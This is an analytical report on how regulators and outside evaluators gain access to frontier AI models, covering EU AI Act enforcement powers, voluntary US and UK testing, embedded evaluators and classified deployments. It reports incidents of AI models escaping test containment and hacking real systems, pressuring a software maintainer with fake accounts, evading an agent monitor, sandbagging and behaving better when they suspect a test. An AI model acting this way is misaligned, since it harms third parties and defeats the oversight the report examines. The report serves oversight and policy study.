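The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can order an AI developer to give it access to a model without going to court first. The publishers suing OpenAI, by contrast, often needed a judge's order to get the evidence they wanted. The Commission gained its power on 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It can fine a developer that refuses, whereas the US and UK governments test models under voluntary agreements with developers.

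The power applies to "general-purpose" models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do a wide range of tasks. The most capable of them count as models with "systemic risk", and their providers have extra duties. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

### When the Commission can evaluate a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page, which has the current text of the law, lists two grounds for evaluating a model. The AI Office may check whether a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) is obeying the Act, but only if the documents it has requested under Article 91 are insufficient. It may also investigate risks to the EU as a whole from a model with systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. In both cases, it must first consult a board of national representatives.

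Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The dialogue can help examiners decide what to request, but it also warns the provider that an evaluation may follow. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to start with informal compliance dialogues, so surprise evaluations seem unlikely. If examiners worry about tampering, they should collect the internal records before the dialogue starts.

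The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the possible fines. A provider that fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, but few of those models are likely to be among the most capable by then.

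A company might pay a single fine rather than reveal something more damaging. Daily penalties would make refusal more expensive, but the AI Act doesn't specify when the Commission can impose them on model providers or how large they can be. Uuk, of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, pointed out this gap in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission's stronger threat is its power to restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. In urgent cases, it can block a model before formal proceedings begin if it has initial evidence of a violation and sees a risk of serious damage. This resembles the FDA's power over drugs from a factory that obstructs an inspection.

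### What the Commission can order

In July 2026, the European Commission adopted detailed rules in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 2 of the Regulation requires each decision on access to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, and to set a deadline. A provider therefore can't meet its obligation by giving examiners an ordinary customer account. It also knows what it has to do, and can challenge the specific decision in court if it thinks the Commission has gone too far.

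The Regulation names six forms of access but doesn't define them, so the uses in this table are interpretations.

| Form of access | What examiners could do with it |
|---|---|
| API (a connection for sending the model requests automatically) | Ask thousands of test questions |
| Internal access | Use models and tools that the provider hasn't released |
| Source code | See how the provider trained the model and filters its answers |
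| Weights | Study the model's internals or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which model and software are running |
| System state, to inspect and modify | Change the model's instructions or memory during a task and see how it reacts |

Training data isn't on the list, but the list is open-ended and the Commission could try to add it. The Commission would normally obtain internal records, such as the minutes of a release meeting, through its separate power to request documents.

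The decision may also set minimum performance requirements, such as how quickly the model answers and how much text it can produce per second. In a hypothetical test, examiners ask 10,000 questions 100 times each because dangerous answers are rare, and the average answer is 1,000 tokens long. Generating the required billion tokens takes about 12 days at 1,000 tokens per second. If the provider limits the examiners to 50 tokens per second, it takes about 231 days, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

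The access must suit the objectives of the evaluation, which protects providers from demands for irrelevant material. Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. This clause is useful because the Commission can't foresee every obstacle. A provider might cap the number of questions, block dangerous prompts or refuse to install the examiners' software, as the publishers say OpenAI did. Disputes will probably centre on the word "materially". A provider could defend a filter as a security measure, and the Commission would have to show that the filter spoiled the evaluation.

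### Access equal to an employee's

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, so examiners can use employees' access as a benchmark. If a provider claims that nobody can read a model's internal signals while it runs, examiners can ask whether the provider's researchers do so. They could also compare their account's permissions with those of an engineer who tests the same model, and ask the provider to explain each difference.

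PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to an earlier draft because the standard would vary between providers. A company that gives its staff little access would have to give the Commission little. But the final text makes clear that the Commission can ask for more access than employees have. A company would also find it hard to lower the standard by restricting its staff, since its researchers need access to develop the model.

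CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, argued that employee-level access goes far beyond what comparable EU laws allow. It wanted the Commission to try an API first and to use deeper access only when necessary. This would expose fewer trade secrets, but examiners using an API may not notice when a model deliberately does badly on a test ("sandbagging"). Uuk cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, an evaluation METR described as "not robust to sandbagging". The final Regulation doesn't require the Commission to try an API first.

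Uuk also wanted an explicit right to test a model with and without its safeguards. The final text doesn't mention this, but employee-level access should cover it at any developer whose staff run both kinds of test.

### Testing without the provider's logs

The Commission may order a provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. This prevents the provider from training its next model on the test questions or adjusting the current one during the evaluation.

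Without logs, however, disputes like the one over the publishers' lost search results at OpenAI are harder to settle. A provider that had stopped monitoring an examiner's account might also not notice if someone stole the password and started copying the model's weights.

CCIA Europe argued that the clause conflicts with the AI Act, which requires providers of the riskiest models to protect them against cyberattacks. It suggested keeping the logs and relying on confidentiality commitments and controlled test environments. A confidentiality commitment is weak protection against a provider willing to cheat. The Commission kept its power but softened the wording. The draft would have let it make providers "disable and remove" their logging, whereas the final text mentions only disabling it.

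The Commission could avoid much of this conflict by setting different rules for different records. A provider could keep recording login times and the amount of data leaving its machines, which would help detect a theft without revealing the test questions. The questions and answers could go into an encrypted log that only the Commission can open. If each side kept a copy of the encrypted file, neither could alter it unnoticed. The Regulation seems to allow this, since the Commission sets the conditions of access and can switch off logging only as far as necessary.

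It would still be hard to confirm that the provider had obeyed, because a company that runs the machines could keep a second, hidden log. Examiners with access to the hosting infrastructure could look for one, but they would need to know the system almost as well as the people who built it.

### Rules for outside experts

The Commission can have outside experts evaluate an AI model. It can choose them through a public call, which may also produce a standing list, or through procurement. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

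When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with an AI provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Experts have to declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. But the Commission only has to consider past contracts, so an expert who worked for the provider six months earlier isn't automatically excluded.

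Other EU agencies are stricter. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the previous three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare interests from the previous five years. He also points out that a focus on contracts misses research grants, free computing power and seats on advisory boards. The duty to declare interests, which the Commission added after the draft, may reveal some of these.

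Tighter rules would leave fewer candidates, as GAO found with bank examiners. Uuk therefore proposed letting people come straight from AI companies until August 2028 and applying stricter limits afterwards. This would help the AI Office find enough people in its first years, but former employees would be judging their old colleagues' work during that time.

The Regulation doesn't restrict where experts can work after an evaluation. An expert could join a provider a week after evaluating its model, although Uuk had asked for a 12-month ban. Experts must keep what they learned secret even after they leave, but this protects the provider's trade secrets rather than the expert's judgement.

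CCIA Europe wanted providers to be able to object to an expert, and the final text lets them submit written concerns. The Commission may then end the appointment if those concerns "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This strict standard should stop providers from using objections to delay a test. The Commission didn't adopt a ban on the same expert evaluating competing companies, though it must consider earlier appointments. A ban would have reduced the risk of leaks between competitors, but it would also have prevented experts from comparing companies as the OCC's lead experts compare banks.

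Experts must promise to protect sensitive information and to maintain "appropriate" security protocols. Before appointing them, the Commission must assess whether they have such protocols or have access to someone else's. It can dismiss an expert who fails to keep information secure. But the Regulation sets no technical standard. A university office that is safe enough for confidential documents may not keep out a foreign intelligence service that wants the weights. Experts should probably examine weights only in a secure setting that someone else has built for the purpose.

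### What changed after the draft

The Commission published its draft in March 2026 and took comments for four weeks. The table combines the final text with accounts from PPC Land, CCIA Europe, Uuk and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

| | March draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's duty | Give access in a timely and effective way | Give access by the deadline, without constraints that materially impede the evaluation |
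| Logging | Disable and remove | Disable |
| Expert's past contracts | 12 months | At least 12 months |
| Expert's declaration of interests | Not required | Required |
| Provider's concerns about an expert | No formal procedure | Written observations |
| Time to answer the Commission's preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Live data shared through an API | Commission chooses the method | Commission chooses, but may invite suggestions |

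The industry gained more time and more chances to object, but it didn't get the access powers limited to APIs. Civil society groups also got only part of what they wanted. Uuk had asked the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed, but the Regulation doesn't require this. Outsiders may therefore never learn what an evaluation found or how much access the examiners had.

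### Whether the Commission can keep a copy of the weights

The Regulation doesn't specify whether "access to model weights" means running tests on weights that stay on the provider's machines or receiving a copy.

The Commission could argue that it sets the conditions of access and that the provider must provide access to everything the evaluation needs. If examiners suspected a provider of swapping models during tests, holding a copy might be the only reliable safeguard. A provider could reply that access doesn't mean custody, and that the list includes hosting infrastructure because the model is supposed to stay there. The comparison with employees would help the provider, since a well-secured developer lets few or no employees take the weights off its systems. The AI Act allows the Commission to request only strictly necessary data, so a court would probably ask why tests on the provider's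 machines weren't enough.

The Regulation specifies no facility for storing weights. Its rules on sending material to the Commission seem designed for documents, which need an electronic signature and must be free of viruses. Companies may use registered mail or hand delivery only in exceptional circumstances, but developers with the strictest security may want to deliver terabytes of weights on encrypted disks.

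CCIA Europe complained that the draft contained no strong security rules for the Commission itself, and the final version didn't add any. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity but doesn't specify whether a developer's weights would be in an isolated vault or on an office network like the OCC's.

The Act also requires authorities to delete data they no longer need, so examiners might be unable to repeat a test years later. The Commission might have grounds to keep a copy for some time, because it has five years to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts that five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years.

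Documents the Commission holds can also reach other companies' advisers. If the Commission accuses a provider of breaking the law, the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full case file, which may include a competitor's secrets. They can't show those secrets to their client, and they must tell the Commission if they join the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold or redact a document from these advisers too.

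### Whether officials can enter a developer's offices

Neither Article 92 nor the Regulation mentions entering premises, but two other EU laws do. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms and search engines, lets Commission officials enter a company's premises, copy its records, seal rooms and ask staff to explain its algorithms. Article 23 of the Digital Markets Act, which aims to keep dominant platforms from shutting out competitors, gives them similar powers. Since EU lawmakers included such a clause in those laws, its absence from Article 92 suggests that officials can't force their way in to evaluate a model.

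In 2026, the EU added an inspection power for AI systems through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. A system is a product built on a model, as ChatGPT is built on OpenAI's models. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the model and for AI in the largest online platforms. Exceptions include some systems used in law enforcement, border management and the courts.

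The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* states that the AI Office may carry out remote or on-site inspections for the systems it supervises. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the Office can impose periodic penalties for non-compliance. During the negotiations, the member states wanted powers similar to those in competition law, with access to "premises, documents, employees and data", according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

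| | Covers | Express power to enter premises |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | General-purpose AI models | No |
| AI Act, as amended by the Digital Omnibus | AI systems under the AI Office | Yes, with safeguards |
| Digital Services Act | Largest online platforms and search engines | Yes |
| Digital Markets Act | Dominant online platforms | Yes |

Officials might therefore be able to enter an office to inspect ChatGPT but not to evaluate the model it runs on. The product and the model often share engineers and records, so officials inspecting the product could still find evidence about the model. But an unreleased model that isn't part of any product may fall outside the inspection power, even if it is more dangerous than the models on sale.

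Another obstacle is that the leading American developers keep most of their researchers and computers in the United States, where EU officials can't enter a building by force. They would need the company's consent or help from the US government. A provider could agree to a visit as a way of giving access, and the threat of losing the EU market might persuade it. The Commission could also inspect a European office, but it might find mainly sales staff and lawyers.

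### How the Commission has used its powers so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one of the questions was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

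The requests came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. If their answers are also insufficient, the AI Office will have met the condition in Article 92 for a compliance evaluation. By early December, the Commission had not announced any order for access to a model, so nobody yet knows how employee-level access or testing without logs will work in practice.

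The companies may dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that this exemption covers the incidents. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is arguably operating in those conditions. If the lawyers are right, the Commission might have to wait until release to examine the models that developers trust least.

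The Commission has at least signalled that it is willing to go further. In September, a spokesman pointed out that it could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to McNeil (2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

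The AI Office is still working out how outside experts should use deep access. In November 2026 it announced a January workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, staff and documents over a long period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long such access should last, who should resolve disputes about its scope and when a provider may redact a report. It also raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and making them wait before they change jobs, which would fill a gap in the rules for experts.

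Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. The unit that would carry out evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Portugal's bank inspections involved almost ten times as many people.

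## Outside testing on access granted by AI developers

Unlike the European Commission, government testers in the US and the UK have to ask AI developers for access to their models. So do private groups such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By late 2026, developers had shown these testers a good deal, including models without safeguards and the code of internal monitoring systems. But the developers controlled many of the terms, such as how long the testers could stay and what they could publish.

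### Government testing in the US and the UK

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models under agreements with their developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

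NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before release and test them again afterwards. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

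The announcement doesn't specify whose computers run the model in an ordinary test, how long CAISI has for testing, whether the developer can record the questions, or what CAISI may publish. A classified test would probably keep the questions from the developer, but an ordinary one might not. Without the full terms, outsiders can't tell how independent CAISI was in any of its evaluations.

NIST describes the goal as "voluntary product improvements". A developer that dislikes a finding can therefore presumably release the model anyway.

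The UK AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary agreements. One test became unusually public because it went wrong. In July 2026, the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported the incident on 4 August and said no harm had resulted. Anthropic planned to study the transcripts, so in this case the developer could see at least some of the testers' prompts and the model's responses.

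The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often, so suspecting a test may partly explain the drop. A single test before release couldn't have provided this comparison.

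### The White House framework

In 2026, the White House also drew up a framework for giving the government early access to new models. As of August, it was withholding the text, so the public couldn't check how early the access began, which officials received it or what happened if a developer refused.

There are good reasons to keep test questions about weapons secret. The reasons for hiding the rules of access are much weaker, because a developer can't use a deadline or a list of participating agencies to cheat on a test. Customers and foreign regulators would need those rules to judge how much to rely on a government test.

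Anthropic has since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge gives private reviewers a larger role but doesn't settle when the government sees a new model or how deeply it can examine the model.

### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

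In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than send questions to a model. They called for white-box access to the model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to information about its development and use, including the developer's code, documentation, training data and internal test results. They also argued that technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the risk of leaks low.

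Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate. A developer may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

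Apollo Research argues that testing the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a developer with access like an employee's. But the facts support the conclusion, because the main model involved was an internal one.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best AI audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Several reviews later that year went further in some respects, but what the reviewers could examine varied greatly.

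### Three weeks inside OpenAI

OpenAI uses an AI model to review what its internal agents do and to send suspicious cases to human staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a trial in which one researcher from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research tested this system. They worked from 21 July to 11 August, mainly to estimate how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and to find out whether agents could in principle defeat the monitoring.

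The reviewers could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the reviewers had an escort and used OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. These rules protect trade secrets, but a company that supplies the devices may be able to see which files the reviewers open.

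They estimated that 75% to 94% of the agent activity from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal agents using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the figure was 99.2%. When the testing began, the monitoring system didn't cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

That omission mattered because misbehaviour can begin during training. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. An outsider who only questioned a finished model could not have discovered that nobody was monitoring these runs.

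OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October. Runs with weaker models could still go unmonitored. Constantin reports that OpenAI also told the researchers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood haven't checked this.

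The trial was also limited to the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and left out changes already under way. The researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI redacted details of at least one vulnerability from the public account. This was reasonable, since the details could help someone exploit a similar flaw. For at least one weakness, the researchers couldn't check whether any agent had used it, so they could show that the monitoring might fail but not how often it had.

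METR had tried a similar exercise at Anthropic, where one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the company's monitoring and security. METR published an account of the work in March 2026. An evaluator with results from two developers can begin to compare them.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. METR reviewed the section on misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. The reviewers had much less access than the pair at OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out.

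They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review shows that reading a document can be worthwhile even without any testing. Someone who read only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring. But Jurkovic and colleagues still depended on the examples Anthropic had put in its internal report. They could recognise that those examples were worrying, but could not search the logs for worse ones.

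Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's feedback. That is reassuring about this review, but under the same arrangement a company could veto a critical report, and the public may never learn that the report existed. The reviews that do appear would then make the company look better than it is.

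In November, METR reviewed another section of the same report on better terms. Anthropic gave METR the private version and a large amount of other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose whether it had and whether the redactions mattered to the findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research.

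| Review in 2026 | What the reviewers could use | Main limit on what they could learn | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident at OpenAI | About 1,300 agent transcripts and conversations with staff | Couldn't query the main model; mostly one week of activity | Could redact |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Code, documents, monitor settings and interviews | System as of 21 July; fixes unchecked | Redacted some details |
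| Anthropic's report, misalignment section | The internal report | No evidence beyond the report | Could redact or veto, but did neither |
| Anthropic's report, research automation section | The internal report and other non-public data | Anthropic supplied the data | Could redact, but METR could say so |

None of these formats would let reviewers reliably catch a company that was trying to deceive them. The two teams at OpenAI could compare what staff said with code or transcripts, while Jurkovic and colleagues could compare only one version of a document with another.

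### Tests that reached real systems

Outside testers can also cause harm. They often measure a model's hacking ability with a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden information. The model usually runs without the safeguards that would block an attack, so the practice network has to contain it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that this containment had failed. An outside company, Irregular, had provided the test environment. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

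Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. It collected login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it. In the third case, an internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

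The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. The first of these three incidents dated to April, but Anthropic only started looking after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

Anthropic's search also missed a case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff found more transcripts with internet access in August, while collecting material for METR. These revealed a fourth incident, from January, in a test built by the same partner. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious and found no other case as serious. METR's review was therefore useful even before METR read the transcripts, because Anthropic had to gather its records for someone else.

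| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The developer | The developer, with an outside partner's test environment | A government body |
| Planned internet access | None | None | Yes |
| How models reached real systems | They exploited an unknown software flaw | Someone had left the connection open by mistake | The testers had allowed internet access |

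The three failures need different remedies. Irregular and Anthropic could have found the open connection with a routine check. No checklist would have included the flaw that OpenAI's models exploited, so OpenAI would have needed to notice the escape as it happened. The British testers had chosen a realistic test and needed rules on which real websites and people the model could contact. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates the British case from the earlier incidents because the model had internet access by design.

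### Who answers for containment

When an outsider builds the test environment, each side can assume that the other has checked it. Irregular supplied the network and chose the fictional company's name, while Anthropic wrote the prompt and supplied a model without its usual safeguards. Neither company knew about the open connection until July. Anthropic acknowledges that either could have tested the connections, watched the runs live or read the transcripts more carefully.

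Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible rule for a developer, which knows the most about what its model can do and decides who receives a version without safeguards. But the statement doesn't settle who would have to compensate the organisations that the models attacked. An agency that tests a model on its own network also can't leave containment to the developer, especially if the developer isn't allowed to watch the tests.

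A testing agreement should therefore name the party responsible for each task. Before every series of tests, one side should try to reach the internet from inside the environment, and the other should repeat the check. Someone with the authority to stop the model should monitor the connection while it is running. The agreement should also specify who contacts any victims if the model gets out.

The developer and the examiners could monitor different things, so that the developer doesn't see the test questions. The developer, or a neutral security company, could watch the network traffic and stop the test if the model contacted an outside address. The examiners would read the transcripts for signs that the model was planning to leave. This division would work less well for a test like the British one, in which the model was supposed to use the internet.

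### The argument over independence

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors stationed inside banks. The following month, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

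The comparison with banking has one important weakness. A bank examiner's access comes from the law, and a bank can't remove an examiner who writes an unwelcome report, whereas METR's access comes from Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because the company can revoke its authority at will. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates.

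METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. The NRC even discourages its resident inspectors from attending social events with plant staff. But these rules are much easier to follow in a large profession. Few people can evaluate the most capable models, and many of those who can have worked or studied with people at the developers.

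Access is probably a bigger problem for METR than money. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, according to METR, so it could turn down any company's fee. But it couldn't investigate OpenAI's agents unless OpenAI gave it access. An evaluator in this position might soften a finding so that the company invites it back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, discusses how reliance on the companies' goodwill affected its judgements. The pilot's terms also let a company leave silently.

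Commercial evaluators have a different conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to build capacity for independent evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in whether they trust the technology. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

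Developers can also influence findings without pressuring anyone, by setting the terms of access. The agreement for the Hugging Face investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and OpenAI's plans to prevent another. OpenAI published its own report on the incident, but the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, didn't see it beforehand and weren't tasked with checking its claims. Greenblatt was open about these exclusions, but a reader told only that METR and Redwood had "investigated the incident" could easily assume that they had examined much more.

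Limited time also constrained the investigators. OpenAI originally planned for two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, partly to deal with gaps in the data, for a total of six days. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, because investigators would have to reproduce the behaviour and trace it to particular training runs. OpenAI's willingness to extend the visit suggests that it wasn't simply trying to obstruct the investigation, but the investigators still needed its permission to fill the gaps.

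The main argument for voluntary access is that it has already produced findings outsiders couldn't have reached alone. The outside researchers at OpenAI learned what the monitor covered by reading the company's code and asking the engineers who built it. An agency with its own copy of the model would have had access to neither the code nor the engineers. A developer's staff may also answer more freely when the purpose is to fix a weakness than when the answer could lead to a fine.

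Voluntary arrangements are also quicker to set up. METR and Redwood finished their investigation of the Hugging Face incident while the European Commission was still sending its first requests for information. Some terms have improved with experience. Anthropic could veto METR's October review, but it can't veto the work of the team now in its offices.

Even that team doesn't have full control. Anthropic supplies the team's computers and workspace and can still require it to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR might be unable to repeat any of its tests.

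Outside evaluators can also be a security risk. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. But a group that works with several developers is an attractive target, and a stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be far more dangerous. This supports keeping the most sensitive work on the developers' machines, even though doing so makes evaluators more dependent on the developers.

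A regulator could make evaluators less dependent on developers, while keeping much of the benefit of voluntary access, by requiring developers to publish the terms of each outside review, including the questions they excluded. It could also require them to give several months' notice before ending an evaluator's access and to let the evaluator publish its reasons for leaving. Developers could still refuse to renew access, but they could no longer keep the refusal from the public.

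## AI models run in government facilities

A government that runs a model on its own machines can repeat a test whenever it likes, and the developer can't watch the tests or cut off access. In 2025, OpenAI let a US nuclear weapons laboratory install one of its commercial models. US government testers also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

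Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI in January. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a reasoning model. Staff installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet.

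By late August, Venado was on a classified network, and researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) shared it. They type questions at their desks, much as they would with the public ChatGPT. These users see the model's answers but not its weights, so the people best placed to steal a copy are those who run the machine. The announcement by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) doesn't identify them or describe how the laboratory guards the stored weights.

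The laboratory was using o3 for research, and listed the ageing of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats among the subjects. It was not deciding whether OpenAI could sell the model. OpenAI also kept some influence over the work. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. That seems sensible between partners, but a regulator couldn't let a developer review its tests.

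The deployment shows that a leading developer will let weights leave its systems if it trusts the facility and wants the customer's business. The developer may be less willing when the recipient could publish an unwelcome finding.

Vox reports that the move to the secure network cut off several scientific projects, even at a laboratory as well equipped as Los Alamos, and that this is one reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. In July, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which oversees the weapons laboratories, still described both as plans.

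### Testing with secret questions

A classified facility is most useful to examiners when the correct answers to their questions are secret. To find out whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, examiners need to know which of its answers are right, and they can't type classified information into a developer's website. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had been testing the company's Claude models for this risk in a top-secret environment.

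CAISI's agreements with developers also allow classified testing, and CAISI lists joint evaluations with the Energy and Defense departments among its tasks. Agencies have good reason not to publish the details of such tests, but without those details outsiders can't tell whether the agency or the developer controlled the machine, or whether the agency kept a copy of the model afterwards.

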